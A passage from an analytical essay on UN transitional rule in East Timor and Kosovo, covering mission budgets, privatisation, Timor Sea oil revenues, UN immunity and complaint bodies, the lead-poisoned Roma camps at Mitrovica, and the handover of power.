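| Who drafted it | UN staff in New York and Dili | government departments in Dili |
| Who approved it | the UN General Assembly | the cabinet and the National Council, plus donors for any new money |
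| Average monthly pay of local staff | $240 | $123 |

The East Timorese had almost no influence on the mission's budget. Kofi Annan asked for $592.3 million, a UN advisory committee recommended less, and the General Assembly did not vote until 23 December 2000, almost halfway through the budget year. La'o Hamutuk complained that residents had no way to take part in reviewing the budget either. The UN's Board of Auditors, appointed by the General Assembly, audits the accounts of peacekeeping missions.

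The East Timorese had more say over the smaller budget, but only through people Vieira de Mello had appointed. Departments sent proposals to the cabinet, and the National Council then considered them. A deputy administrator chaired the budget committee under the UN's budget law for the territory.

The member states reasonably controlled the budget they paid for, but residents also bore some of the mission's costs. The Asian Development Bank estimated that heavy military vehicles had done $21 million of damage to the roads. By April 2001 UNTAET had provided less than $5 million for road maintenance related to the military operation.

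In May 2000 Gusmão threatened to pull out of a donors' conference in Lisbon unless UNTAET explained where its money went. Dodd (2000), in *UN rejects waste claim*, reported that UNTAET denied one of the stories behind the dispute, that it planned to spend $15 million on police vehicles. The conference took place in June, and donors supported another $16 million for the territory's budget, according to UNTAET's own newsletter, Tais Timor (*UNTAET seeks additional US$16 million for East Timor*, 2000).

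A year later Vieira de Mello again asked donors for money, to support a $65 million budget for 2001–02. UN News' *UN mission chief calls for funds in final stretch before independence* (2001) quotes him as expecting a deficit of $20 million "just to keep the basic operations of government running". That same month the mission's own financial year ended with $35.4 million unspent, mainly because it had employed fewer police and staff than planned. Vieira de Mello could not use this money to cover the deficit, because only the General Assembly could decide what happened to it.

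Chesterman argues that it makes sense for peacekeepers and a local government to have separate funds, but that the separation is arbitrary when the peacekeeping operation is itself the government, as it was in East Timor. He would prefer compulsory contributions to pay for reconstruction as well, though he thinks this unlikely because the peacekeeping budget is already strained. Failing that, he suggests a trust fund run jointly by local and international members. Donors have resisted even milder versions of such a fund, partly because they would lose the freedom to choose projects that are popular at home.

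His criticism seems right to me only for government services, because member states would hardly have agreed to an open-ended duty to rebuild a country. If a rule had let the administrator move a little over half of the mission's unspent money into the territory's budget, that money would have covered the whole 2001 deficit.

In Kosovo too, member states paid for UNMIK, while taxes, customs duties and donors paid for the territory's own services. After 2001 the elected Assembly could debate spending, but the administrator kept final authority over Kosovo's budget.

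### How much reached the East Timorese

In a later chapter on East Timor, Chesterman estimates that only around a tenth of the mission's annual budget of over $500 million reached the East Timorese. An Associated Press count covering all kinds of aid over a longer period, published in the Los Angeles Times' *Billions in international aid for East Timor missing its target*, gives a similar share. Donors gave more than $8.8 billion after the 1999 vote, and perhaps a tenth of it entered the local economy.

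The mission's accounts make such a low share plausible. Soldiers and military observers cost $231 million, or 44 per cent of all spending in 2000–01, and much of this went to the governments that had sent them. Aircraft cost $56 million, nearly as much as the whole East Timorese administration. UNTAET's local employees, who numbered about 2,000, were to receive some $5.5 million in pay, around one per cent of the mission's budget. A low share does not mean the money was wasted, because the troops kept the militias out, which was worth a great deal to people who had lost their homes in 1999.

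Chesterman's best-known example is weaker than his general point. He writes that the mission at one point spent $27 million a year on bottled water for international staff, about half the budget of the East Timorese government. La'o Hamutuk estimated about $4 million for 2000–01, based on a daily allotment of 29,000 bottles at 37.5 cents each. Civilian staff in Dili had received more water before January 2001, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Chesterman's figure may include transport or refer to an earlier period. The lower figure is better supported for that year, but $4 million is still a lot to spend on water that a purification plant could have supplied to residents as well.

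The gap between UN and local pay distorted East Timor's labour market. International staff cost an average of $7,800 a month, including a living allowance, more than sixty times what an East Timorese civil servant earned. The UN also paid its local staff nearly twice as much as the administration it was trying to build could afford. UNTAET filled none of its 19 posts for local professionals, which the UN's financial report attributes to differences in pay between the mission and the territory's administration.

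UNTAET's international employees and soldiers paid no tax in East Timor. La'o Hamutuk's estimates of the lost tax add up to about $57 million a year, almost as much as the territory's budget. This total is on the high side, since few governments tax visiting soldiers or UN officials. The UN deducted about 30 per cent from its international staff's salaries but credited the money towards their home countries' UN dues.

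The dispute over contractors' taxes is more troubling. UNTAET's law required businesses to pay tax, but some companies working for the UN claimed an exemption that originated in a UN convention of the 1940s. According to La'o Hamutuk, some contracts obliged the UN to pay any tax that the territory charged the contractor. UNTAET was therefore deciding, as the government, whether the UN would have to pay millions of dollars to East Timor. A trustee should not make such a decision alone, because it has an interest in the outcome.

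### Selling socially owned firms in Kosovo

Kosovo had about 500 "socially owned" enterprises, a form of ownership unique to communist Yugoslavia. Under the 1974 constitution their assets belonged to society as a whole, and the enterprises had only the right to use them. It was unclear whether the state, the municipalities or the workers' councils represented "society". In the 1990s Serbian authorities replaced managers and workers and let some people, often Serbs, turn social property into private property. Many ownership records disappeared in the 1999 war.

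UNMIK took about three years to settle on a way to deal with these firms. In June 2002 Michael Steiner, who had succeeded Haekkerup as administrator, signed two regulations, which UNMIK's *SRSG Steiner signs privatization regulations* describes. They created the Kosovo Trust Agency, which the European Union managed for the UN, and a Special Chamber of the Supreme Court to hear disputes about the agency. In a speech recorded in UNMIK's *SRSG Michael Steiner addresses University of Pristina on privatization*, Steiner said that the "legal chaos after 1989" made it uncertain who had legitimate claims, and he presented the agency's trusteeship as the answer.

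The usual method was a "spin-off", which OSCE's *Privatization in Kosovo* (2008) explains in detail:

1. The agency created a new company and moved the old firm's useful assets into it, along with selected debts. Most debts and employees stayed with the old firm.
2. It auctioned the shares in the new company to the highest bidder. For large firms it also weighed promises of jobs and investment, which together made up half the score.
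3. It set aside 20 per cent of the price for the old firm's workers and held the rest in trust for creditors and owners.
4. It closed down the old firm and was meant to pay the claims from the money it held.

The firms had only been entitled to use their land, not to own it. A regulation of May 2003 converted this right into a 99-year lease that buyers could sell or borrow against, according to IWPR's *Serbia Angered by Kosovo Privatisation*. The landowners kept formal title, but a lease that long leaves them little of practical value.

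The biggest legal doubt arose because the agency could sell an asset before establishing who owned it. A person who later proved ownership could claim money but could not get the property back. The OSCE considered that this could amount to expropriation without the safeguards that the European Convention on Human Rights requires. It also noted that no law in Kosovo defined a "trust", on which the scheme depended, and that the regulation defined an "owner" as anyone "with a claim to ownership".

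Armbruster (2003), in *UN Plans Kosovo Asset Sell-Off*, reported shortly before the first sales that UNMIK also had no valuations of the firms it was selling. UNMIK's spokeswoman said resolution 1244 covered the sales, although the resolution does not mention selling property. Serbia and local trade unions objected. The Serbian government claimed many of the firms as a successor to Yugoslavia, and it complained that it was still servicing $1.5 billion of foreign debt that Kosovo's firms owed.

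The agency sold 20 firms in its first two rounds, all but one to Kosovo Albanians, for a total of around €24 million. In October 2003 an American businessman sued it in New York over a timber plant in Peja, and it suspended the third round. IWPR's *Kosovo's Privatisation Hiccups* (2005) says the lawsuit was probably not the direct cause. The agency's international staff had worried for some time that people could sue them personally outside Kosovo, and the UN had refused to give them worldwide immunity. The agency's board resumed the tender about two weeks later, but it had still not ratified the earlier sales, so buyers who had paid could neither take over their firms nor get their money back.

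Harri Holkeri, the next administrator, ended the deadlock in March 2004. He concluded that the board was not doing its job and told its chairman to have it ratify eleven sales and start a third round. He informed Kosovo's prime minister, Bajram Rexhepi, the same day, according to UNMIK's *SRSG Harri Holkeri's Decisions on KTA Matters* (2004). In September the agency announced provisional winners for 19 firms at a total price of €16.2 million, according to ECIKS's *Third privatization round in Kosovo successful* (2004).

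Holkeri was not overriding Kosovo's elected leaders, since Rexhepi had demanded a quick restart when the agency stopped selling in 2003. The agency's board also had local members, who eventually held four of its eight seats: three ministers, including one from the Serb community, and the head of the trade union federation. The administrator appointed them, and a UN official chaired the board. The people with the strongest grievance were those with ownership claims from before 1999, who were often in Serbia and had no part in choosing Kosovo's ministers.

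The case for selling was fairly strong. Many firms were idle, investors would not put money into assets they could not control, and nobody knew when Kosovo's final status would be settled. The machinery could have rusted in the meantime. A trustee can reasonably sell something that is losing value, so long as the proceeds go to the right people, but UNMIK did poorly at distributing them. According to the agency's deputy director, quoted in ECIKS (2006), workers had received €7.5 million of the €50 million due to them. By November 2007 the agency had been involved in privatising about 320 firms and was closing down 110, but it had not completed any liquidations, and creditors were still waiting for payment.

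The courts restrained the privatisation agency more than they had been able to restrain executive detention. In 2007 the Special Chamber ruled that the agency could not cancel a tender as it pleased, remarking that "absolute administrative discretion is now a myth". It later held that parts of UNMIK's privatisation rules violated the European Convention and that the Convention took precedence. By then the agency had sold many of the better firms.

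### Theft from the power company

UNMIK also ran Kosovo's public utilities. A senior German official in its economic branch, which the European Union led, diverted more than $4 million intended for the electricity company while the power supply was failing. Kosovo's residents bore the loss, and a court in Bochum, Germany, convicted him in 2003. The case shows how much accountability depended on an official's home country. It raises no hard question about a trustee's powers, because diverting the money would be wrong for any trustee.

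Supervision of the utilities improved slowly. When Holkeri intervened in March 2004, he also told the Trust Agency's board to take "urgent steps" to set up corporate structures for publicly owned firms, so that it could act on their audits.

### Oil and gas in the Timor Sea

In 1989 Australia and Indonesia agreed to share equally the revenue from a large area of seabed between East Timor and Australia. UNTAET kept the terms in force for a time after Indonesia left, and the oil companies paid tax without interruption. La'o Hamutuk reports that their payments went into a trust account until UNTAET had set up a tax system.

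UNTAET then negotiated a much better split in the Timor Sea Arrangement of July 2001, which would give East Timor 90 per cent of the revenue from the shared area and Australia 10 per cent. Peter Galbraith, a UN official in the cabinet, and Mari Alkatiri, then one of its East Timorese members, signed for East Timor, and Australia's foreign and resources ministers signed for Australia. The arrangement would become a treaty only if an independent East Timor agreed, and the new government signed one on 20 May 2002, its first day in office.

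The UN's negotiations over Timor Sea oil were a better way for a trustee to act than UNMIK's property sales in Kosovo, because an East Timorese leader took part and the new state could have refused the result. Refusal would have been hard in practice, since East Timor was very poor and oil companies wanted settled terms before investing. In Kosovo, however, buyers received 99-year leases that no later government had to confirm.

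The arrangement did not fix the seabed boundary, which determines who owns the fields outside the shared area. One of these, Laminaria/Corallina, began producing in 1999. La'o Hamutuk calculated that Australia had received about $1 billion from it over three years, roughly ten times its non-military aid to East Timor, while East Timor had received nothing. The institute, which was campaigning on the issue, argued that international law gave the field to East Timor. Australia disputed the claim.

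Indonesia also had an interest in the boundary. In February 2001 a manager at its state oil company said that Indonesia might still obtain some rights, because no border between the three countries existed yet. UNTAET (2001) listed "maritime delineation" among the subjects of its talks with Indonesia that May.

Leaving the boundary open was probably right for a government with less than a year left, since a permanent line would have been the hardest decision for its successor to undo. But it meant that Australia kept collecting revenue from the disputed field in the meantime. East Timor and Australia did not sign a treaty on a permanent boundary until 2018.

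## Complaints against the administration

People in Kosovo usually could not sue the UN administration, because the UN is immune from legal action in national courts. This immunity rests on a convention that the General Assembly adopted in 1946 to protect the organisation from governments. Without immunity, a host state could use its control of courts, police and tax offices to arrest UN officials or freeze the UN's bank accounts, and so influence decisions that belong to all the member states.

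UN immunity limits the legal options of someone with a grievance against a UN office, but normally their own government can still take up the case. In Kosovo, the UN was the government. UNMIK, the UN mission, appointed the judges and ran the police, so there was no host state in Pristina that could interfere with its work, and its immunity mainly protected it from legal claims by the people it governed.

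### The immunity regulation

Kouchner signed UNMIK's *Regulation No. 2000/47* (2000) on 18 August 2000 and backdated it to 10 June 1999, so it also covered the mission's first fourteen months. UNMIK, its property and its money were immune from any legal process. No court in Kosovo could try the administrator, his deputies or the police commissioner for anything they did there, whether official or private, and the administrator could add other senior officials to this group. The rest of the staff, including people hired locally, were immune for what they said and did in their official work. Nobody could arrest anyone in either group. KFOR's foreign soldiers were subject only to the courts of the countries that had sent them.

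UNMIK's staff kept their immunity after leaving the job and would keep it after the mission closed. They still had to respect the law in Kosovo, but nobody there could enforce that duty without the UN's agreement.

The regulation justifies immunity in one sentence, on the ground that it serves the interests of UNMIK and KFOR and not those of the individuals. Marek Nowicki, a Polish human rights lawyer who was Ombudsperson in Kosovo, rejected this in a special report of April 2001. The final report of the Human Rights Advisory Panel (2016), a later complaints body on which Nowicki also sat, summarises his argument. He wrote that immunity exists to stop a host government from interfering with an international organisation, and that this reason did not apply to an organisation acting as the state. He also argued that no democratic state under the rule of law gives itself total immunity from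 administrative, civil and criminal responsibility. He concluded that the regulation was incompatible with international human rights standards.

UNMIK had better arguments for its immunity from the local courts than the one it published. Because of threats and ethnic bias in those courts in 2000, a UN police officer who had arrested a popular KLA veteran could reasonably have feared a trial in Kosovo. Member states had also paid for the mission and might not have accepted judgments against its funds. These were reasons to choose the court carefully, but UNMIK could have let panels with a majority of foreign judges, like those it used for sensitive criminal cases, hear civil claims against it. Even with the weakness of the judges' short contracts, people would have been better off than with no court. The Special Chamber later ruled against UNMIK's privatisation agency, which showed that the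 administration could function under some judicial control.

Outside that one field, a person with a complaint against UNMIK had the following options.

| Channel | Who could use it | What it could decide | Did UNMIK have to obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver of immunity | no set procedure for victims; the Secretary-General decided | that a court could try a member of staff | yes, once he had waived |
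| UN claims process | people who had suffered injury or loss of property | compensation for material damage or physical harm | the UN decided the claims itself |
| Ombudsperson, from 2000 until early 2006 | any person or organisation | findings and recommendations | no |
| Human Rights Advisory Panel, 2007 to 2016 | alleged victims who complained by 31 March 2010 | findings and recommendations | no |
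| European Court of Human Rights | nobody, in practice | nothing, since it declined jurisdiction | not applicable |

### Waivers and the UN's claims process

Under the regulation, the Secretary-General had "the right and the duty" to waive a staff member's immunity if he believed that the immunity would impede the course of justice and that waiving it would not harm UNMIK's interests. He therefore judged both the needs of justice and the interests of his own organisation. The clause covers only personnel and includes no procedure for lifting UNMIK's own immunity. It also does not say how a victim could request a waiver or challenge a refusal.

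The Secretary-General did use this power. In an October 2004 internal memo arguing against any new form of judicial review, the second most senior official in UNMIK wrote that immunity had been waived in a significant number of cases. The Human Rights Advisory Panel, which quotes the memo, gives no figure. Waivers were useful only against individuals, for offences such as assault or theft, and did not help a family whose complaint was that the police had never looked for a missing son.

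UNMIK and KFOR were each to set up a commission to handle claims for injury and property damage. The commissions would not deal with harm that arose from "operational necessity", a term the regulation does not define. The exception clearly fits soldiers who flatten a fence to reach a firefight, but it is much harder to apply to a government, because almost everything a government does is part of its operations. A 1998 General Assembly resolution had already limited such claims, allowing UN missions to compensate people for material damage or physical harm but not for suffering. In 2007 the campaign group Human Rights Watch found that people were still complaining about the lack of clear procedures for payment when international forces in Kosovo caused loss.

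### The Ombudsperson

An ombudsperson investigates complaints against public bodies, usually without the power to overrule them. UNMIK created the post in Kosovo on 30 June 2000, and Nowicki held it from July 2000 to December 2005. The idea came from the autonomy agreement that Yugoslavia had rejected in 1999. Anyone could complain to him about a violation of human rights or an abuse of power by UNMIK or local institutions, and he received many complaints. He could investigate, visit detainees, inspect prisons and advise on whether a law met international standards.

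Nowicki could not give binding orders. In March 2004 he told a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly that if he found a violation, he could report it to the administrator, who was the final supervisor of the body that had committed it and had often committed it himself. According to the Panel on which Nowicki later served, UNMIK frequently did not cooperate with him or carry out his recommendations.

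His reports still had some effect, since Haekkerup created the commission on executive detention after one of them. His language grew stronger over time. In 2002 he concluded that UNMIK was not organised on democratic principles and did not follow the rule of law. In 2003 he wrote that continuing abuses of authority reflected UNMIK's "indifference to the rule of law by which the rest of Europe is bound".

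UNMIK deserves credit for appointing an independent critic, paying for his office and letting him publish. Few governments in the region had done as much by 2000. But publicity works best against rulers who need votes, and an unelected administrator could ignore a damning annual report.

UNMIK removed its own acts from the Ombudsperson's jurisdiction in early 2006, as it prepared to hand the institution over to Kosovo. The new complaints panel meant to take over this work did not hold its first session until November 2007. For almost two years, while UNMIK still ran the police and the justice system, neither body handled complaints against it. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Norwegian Helsinki Committee pointed out in March 2008 that UNMIK had provided no effective redress for abuses during this gap.

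### What existed in East Timor

The East Timorese had even fewer options. The 1946 convention protected UNTAET in the same way, and the same General Assembly rules governed claims against it. UNTAET did have an ombudsperson towards the end of its rule, but it never issued a regulation defining the office's powers. It had no equivalent of Kosovo's advisory panel, which was the first of its kind in a UN mission. The East Timorese also had no regional human rights court to apply to.

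UNTAET governed for only 31 months, which partly excuses its lack of a complaints panel, since Kosovo's took more than eight years to appear. But because a mission can be this short, a complaints office has to exist from the start if it is to help anyone. Otherwise, by the time the mission has found staff and agreed on rules, the people with the most serious complaints may be dealing with a different government.

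### Why the European Court of Human Rights declined

Nearly all of Europe is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, and people who cannot get justice at home can apply to the court in Strasbourg that enforces it. UNMIK had made the Convention part of Kosovo's law, so it was natural for people there to try applying to the court.

Two of these cases reached the Grand Chamber, the court's most senior formation. In *Behrami*, the family of two boys complained that French troops had failed to deal with unexploded NATO cluster bombs, one of which had killed one boy and maimed the other. In *Saramati*, a man complained about being detained by KFOR without a court's authority. Both sued the countries that had sent the soldiers. According to Human Rights Watch, they waited more than six years before the court declared the cases inadmissible in May 2007.

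The judges first decided that these acts were legally the UN's. The Security Council had delegated its Chapter VII powers to KFOR but kept ultimate authority and control over it, and UNMIK, which was responsible for clearing the bombs, was part of the UN. The UN has never joined the Convention, so the court could not judge it. The judges also declined to hold the troops' home countries responsible, because reviewing what states did under a Council mandate would interfere with the UN's work of keeping the peace.

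The main criticism of this reasoning concerns the word "ultimate". The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that advises the General Assembly, was then drafting rules on the responsibility of international organisations. Under its draft, when a state lends troops to an organisation, their conduct counts as the organisation's only if the organisation has effective control over it. KFOR took orders from NATO commanders and national governments. The Security Council had authorised the force and received reports on it, but had no say in individual arrests. If a general power to authorise and end an operation is enough to make the troops' conduct the UN's, governments can escape the Convention by getting a Security Council resolution first.

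The critics' argument is the stronger one in the case of KFOR. The court moved some way towards their position in 2011, when it held the United Kingdom responsible for detaining a man in Iraq even though the Security Council had authorised the multinational force there.

The result would have been the same for UNMIK under either test, because the mission was a UN body under a UN official. In 2006 the court had already dismissed a claim by Roma groups against the mission because an international administration was not a party to the Convention. Only the UN could have changed this, by agreeing to let the court or some other body judge its administration.

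### How UNMIK designed the Human Rights Advisory Panel

The Council of Europe, which the Strasbourg court belongs to, had been pressing the UN to do that. In October 2004 its advisory body on constitutional law, the Venice Commission, published an opinion on Kosovo that listed unlawful detention, uninvestigated killings and abductions, slow and unfair trials, and the lack of any effective remedy. UNMIK's leadership then considered three responses: accepting the jurisdiction of the Strasbourg court, agreeing with the Council of Europe to set up a human rights court for Kosovo, or creating a panel that could only give advice.

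In January 2005 the administrator recommended the third option to New York. He argued that the other two would conflict with UNMIK's immunity and might limit the UN's freedom to interpret its own mandate. The Venice Commission had accepted an advisory panel as a temporary step, but on the understanding that UNMIK would follow its findings unless the administrator personally decided that extraordinary reasons prevented this. The OSCE was more critical, and warned that a body that could not bind the government would give the impression that UNMIK stood above the law and would largely duplicate the Ombudsperson.

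UNMIK and the UN's lawyers in New York removed most of what would have made the panel strong:

- An early version would have let it comment on draft regulations. UNMIK dropped this.
- The draft gave it the power to require officials to appear and to produce documents. The lawyers in New York objected that this amounted to judicial power over UN staff, and the final text left each request to the administrator.
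- The Venice Commission had wanted victims to be able to seek specific redress, including compensation. The regulation does not mention it.
- The administrator received "exclusive authority and discretion" to decide whether to act on a finding.

UNMIK issued the regulation creating the Panel on 23 March 2006. The administrator appointed the Panel's three international jurists on the proposal of the president of the European Court of Human Rights. They could apply eight human rights instruments, a wider range than the court uses, but only to UNMIK and not to KFOR. They could consider only events from 23 April 2005 onwards, unless an older violation was continuing. UNMIK's lawyers justified this date by saying that evidence becomes unreliable with time. The date also excluded almost six years of UN rule, including the riots of March 2004, in which 19 people died by the UN's count and crowds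 burned hundreds of Serb and other minority homes.

The Panel began with one executive officer and one administrative assistant, and its members spent much of their early time asking foreign embassies to lend them lawyers. Its office was inside UNMIK's guarded compound, which the public could not enter freely, and UNMIK refused to move it. UNMIK produced a television advertisement about the Panel but did not budget for airtime, so a Serbian-language station with a small audience showed it a few times for free, and the Albanian version never aired.

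Much of this comes from the final report of the Panel, whose members had by then been in dispute with UNMIK for years. They blamed hostility for some things that may have been ordinary disorganisation in a mission that expected to close by 2008. The changes to the draft are harder to explain as disorganisation, because UN lawyers gave their reasons in writing.

### The 2007 shootings and the new rules of 2009

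On 10 February 2007 Vetëvendosje, an Albanian movement for self-determination, organised a large march through Pristina against a UN envoy's plan for Kosovo's final status. After the protest turned violent, international police used tear gas and rubber bullets, killing two men, Mon Balaj and Arben Xheladini, and injuring many others. The officers who fired the bullets belonged to a Romanian unit serving under UNMIK.

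Kosovo's provisional government apologised at once, and its interior minister resigned three days later, although his ministry did not command the Romanian unit. Human Rights Watch reported that senior UNMIK officials took several days to express regret. On 14 February UNMIK dismissed its police commissioner, a day after the head of the mission had endorsed him.

The victims' side took the case to the Panel, which planned to hold its first public hearing in a courtroom in Pristina. In December 2008 the head of UNMIK refused the venue, writing that it would create the "entirely inappropriate impression that a court is sitting over UNMIK". The Panel then arranged to use the headquarters of EULEX, the European Union mission that had just taken over police and justice. EULEX withdrew its offer days before the hearing because it worried about being associated with a sensitive part of UNMIK's past.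 On 19 March 2009 the Panel met in private in a container on UNMIK's premises.

When the Panel scheduled another public hearing for June, the head of UNMIK announced that the mission would not attend. On 17 October 2009 he issued new rules. The Panel had to reject any complaint that was, or might become, the subject of the UN's internal claims process, even if it had already accepted the complaint. Hearings could only clarify facts, and the sides could not argue points of law. The Panel could not make decisions while any of its three seats was empty, and one was empty at the time. The rules also barred it from accepting complaints after 31 March 2010.

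The Panel had to drop the shootings case. It reopened the case in 2012 over UNMIK's objection, after the claims process had ended, reasoning that UNMIK's deadline would otherwise have barred a complaint that was valid when the families made it. In its opinion of February 2015, eight years after the deaths, the Panel found that the police had used force that was not absolutely necessary and that the investigation had been prompt but neither independent nor sufficiently thorough.

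The regulation gave the Panel only advisory powers, so UNMIK had some grounds for insisting that it was not a court, and perhaps for the hearing rules. But an advisory body can hear both sides in public without becoming a court. The rule on internal claims had a more serious effect, because it let the UN keep a case away from independent experts for as long as the UN's own officials took to process it.

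### What the Panel found and what UNMIK did

The Panel received 527 complaints, 352 of them in 2009, and most came from Kosovo Serbs. It issued 335 opinions finding that UNMIK had violated human rights. bne IntelliNews' *Human rights panel slams violations by UN mission in Kosovo* reported that the Panel found violations in 83 of the 88 cases in its last batch, and that many more people had wanted to complain but had missed the deadline.

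Most of the complaints from 2009 came from relatives of people who had disappeared or been killed, mainly in the violence around 1999. The Panel could not consider the killings themselves because they had happened too long ago. But the right to life includes a duty to investigate suspicious deaths, and the Panel treated UNMIK's failure to investigate as a violation that continued into 2005. In 233 cases it found that UNMIK's police and prosecutors had not investigated properly. In a 2013 summary of the first of these opinions, Amnesty International noted that some cases had not been investigated at all.

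The Panel made allowance for UNMIK's difficulties, accepting that investigators in a post-war territory may work slowly and with few resources. It also pointed out that by 2003 the Secretary-General himself was describing Kosovo's police and justice system as well functioning, which made it hard for UNMIK to argue in the years that followed that the mission was still new.

Other opinions concerned property. Thousands of people, many of them displaced Serbs, had filed claims in the local courts for damage to their homes, and UNMIK's justice department had asked the courts to suspend the claims, which delayed them for at least four years. In another case the Panel found that UNMIK's rules for sharing the proceeds of privatisation had disadvantaged minority workers, whom the conflict had often driven out of their jobs. It also found that a monthly pension of €45 was too low to meet a retired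 man's basic needs. This finding is more debatable, since a poor territory cannot pay everyone much more.

In its *Annual Report 2010*, the Human Rights Advisory Panel was still hopeful, noting that UNMIK seemed to take its recommendations seriously and meant to follow them where possible. By the end of its work, the Panel concluded that UNMIK had taken no meaningful action on any of them. In cases of missing and murdered people, the Panel typically asked for three things, and UNMIK responded differently to each.

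The first recommendation was to restart the investigations. UNMIK no longer controlled the police, so it wrote to EULEX, which set up a task force in 2013. Two years later EULEX said it would not reopen the cases and would pass them to Kosovo's authorities. Many of the relatives were Serbs who had gone to an international body because they did not feel safe with local ones.

The Panel also asked for a public apology in the media. The head of UNMIK instead sent each family a form letter expressing deep regret for the lack of an effective investigation and for the distress it had caused. A representative of the families told the Serbian newspaper *Vesti* that the only apology they wanted was an investigation.

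On compensation, UNMIK cited a General Assembly rule that limits payment to material damage and physical harm. This was a real obstacle, because the relatives were asking for payment for mental suffering and only the Assembly could change the rule. UNMIK raised the problem with the Security Council in 2015, without result. Its other argument, that Kosovo's new authorities were now responsible for such payments, was much weaker. Amnesty International replied that UNMIK owed the reparation because its own police had been in charge of the investigations. No complainant received compensation as a result of the Panel's work.

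The Panel closed at the end of June 2016. Its last annual report was unusually bitter for an official document. In a passage quoted by Prishtina Insight, the Panel wrote that complainants had been "victimized twice", first by the original violation and then by trusting the process. According to Romea.cz's *UN internal human rights oversight body says it failed*, the members also apologised to the complainants for their part in a "sham".

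The Panel was more measured in its final report. It recommended that a future body be able to issue binding opinions and cover the soldiers as well as the civilian administration. It also recommended that UN headquarters create the body at the same time as the mission, instead of leaving the mission to design its own supervisor. This last recommendation is the most persuasive if the account of the drafting in 2005 and 2006 is right. In UNMIK's *SRSG's statement to the press* of 22 July 2016, the head of the mission welcomed the final report and thanked the Panel for working in a challenging context.

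### The camps at Mitrovica

One group of families from the Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian minorities tried almost every channel described above. They came from the Roma Mahala, a neighbourhood in the south of Mitrovica. *UNMIK and lead-poisoned Roma IDP camps* (Rorke, 2016) describes how Albanian extremists looted the neighbourhood and burned it down in June 1999. The families fled to the Serb-controlled north of the town.

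Between October 1999 and January 2000 the UN refugee agency and its partners, under UNMIK's overall authority, housed displaced families in three camps, Česmin Lug, Žitkovac and Kablare. About 600 people ended up living there. The camps stood beside Trepča, a mining and smelting complex that had been producing lead since the 1930s, and lead dust blew from its waste heaps. Kouchner said the camps would close within 45 days, by which time the families would have permanent homes.

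Lead accumulates in the body and can permanently damage the brain, kidneys and nerves, especially in small children. UNMIK learned of the danger early, in the summer of 2000, when random blood tests showed alarming levels among the residents. The experts who reported the results recommended moving everyone immediately. In August UNMIK took control of Trepča and partly shut it down, citing the risk to health, but the camps stayed open. The Society for Threatened Peoples, a German organisation that campaigned for the families, reported that UNMIK also tested policemen who had been jogging near two of the camps and sent them home for treatment.

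The World Health Organization tested the residents again in 2004. Doctors recommend treatment when a child's blood contains 45 micrograms of lead per decilitre. Every child under six in the tests had a life-threatening level, and most results were over 65, the highest value the instruments could show. The Red Cross, Amnesty International and Nowicki then pressed UNMIK for an evacuation. Nowicki said he suspected that the authorities were treating these people this way only because they were Roma. In October 2005 Kai Eide, the Secretary-General's envoy, described the situation as an emergency and called for the immediate removal of the camps.

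UNMIK responded in 2006 by moving about 400 people to Osterode, a former French army base next to the old camps, which it described as "lead safer". It also began to rebuild homes in the Mahala. Only some residents received treatment to remove lead from their blood, which lasted a few months and stopped after October 2007. Kosovo's authorities took over responsibility for the camps in 2008. Two camps still held around 600 people in February 2010 and began to close only at the end of that year.

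Campaigners estimated that about 80 people had died in the camps by early 2009. Doctors did not carry out autopsies and medical records were poor, so it is impossible to know how many died from lead poisoning. The blood results are far stronger evidence of harm.

After the Strasbourg court rejected the Roma claim in 2006, 138 residents, about half of them children, complained to the Panel in 2008. The Panel had to drop their case under the rules of October 2009 because they had also applied to the UN's internal claims process. UN lawyers in New York eventually rejected those claims on the ground that they concerned how UNMIK had carried out its mandate and were not private-law claims. The process was badly suited to a government, because victims had less chance of compensation when the decision that harmed them was closer to an act of governing.

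The families then returned to the Panel, which adopted its opinion on 26 February 2016 and released it on 8 April, according to ASIL, the American Society of International Law. The Panel called UNMIK's record shameful and found violations of the rights to life, to health, to private and family life, and to freedom from inhuman treatment, as well as discrimination and breaches of the conventions on women and children. UNMIK had not told residents enough about the risk or systematically monitored their blood. Pregnant women had not been regularly screened, and some had reportedly ended their own pregnancies for fear that their babies would be born with abnormalities.

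UNMIK had defended itself by citing the chaos of 1999 and the lack of a safe site that everyone would accept. The first defence has some force for the winter of 1999, when the families needed shelter quickly and could not safely go home, but little for the years after the tests of 2000. The Panel did not find sufficient evidence that moving 600 people would have been a disproportionate burden for UNMIK, which was then governing a territory of almost two million. UNMIK also blamed the residents for smelting car batteries in the camps. Some may have done so, but the Panel concluded that the smelter and its waste were the main source of the lead. It also rejected UNMIK's argument that Roma had always lived in poor conditions, which it considered possibly discriminatory.

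The Panel recommended a public apology and compensation for material and other damage. CGLJ's *Kosovo Panel* reports that two of the UN's independent experts, on minorities and on displaced people, supported this. UNMIK had relied on the General Assembly's rule in the case of the relatives of the missing, but it could not do so here because lead poisoning is a physical harm. At the end of April 2016 the Secretary-General told the Security Council that there had been no progress on compensation.

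In 2017 the UN expressed regret and announced a trust fund for projects to help the Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian communities in general, with no payments to the people who had been poisoned. A state that loses a human rights case has to pay from its own budget, but the UN fund relied on voluntary contributions, and governments gave very little.

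## Handing power back

When relatives of Kosovo's missing people asked UNMIK for compensation, the mission replied that Kosovo's new authorities were now responsible. The two sides could argue about this because the UN never formally handed Kosovo over to anyone. In East Timor, the UN transferred power at midnight on a date known more than six months in advance.

The Security Council had not settled how to judge whether the inhabitants of either territory were ready to govern. Kofi Annan suggested a general test in his April 2001 report, *No Exit Without Strategy*. He argued that peace lasts when people can settle their society's ordinary conflicts peacefully through their own state, even though the conflicts remain. This standard is modest and probably right. The UN did not formally apply it to East Timor or Kosovo, but it is useful for judging both exits.

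### East Timor's timetable

The East Timorese went from their first national election to independence in less than nine months:

1. On 30 August 2001 they elected the Constituent Assembly. Fretilin won 55 of the 88 seats, five short of the 60 votes needed to adopt a constitution.
2. The Assembly first met on 15 September, with 90 days to write the text.
3. On 22 October it asked the UN to hand over sovereignty on 20 May 2002, and the Security Council endorsed the date nine days later.
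4. On 22 March 2002, after about twice the time allowed, the Assembly adopted the constitution by 72 votes to 14.
5. On 14 April voters elected Xanana Gusmão president with more than 80 per cent of the vote.
6. On 20 May Annan handed over power, and a smaller UN support mission replaced UNTAET.

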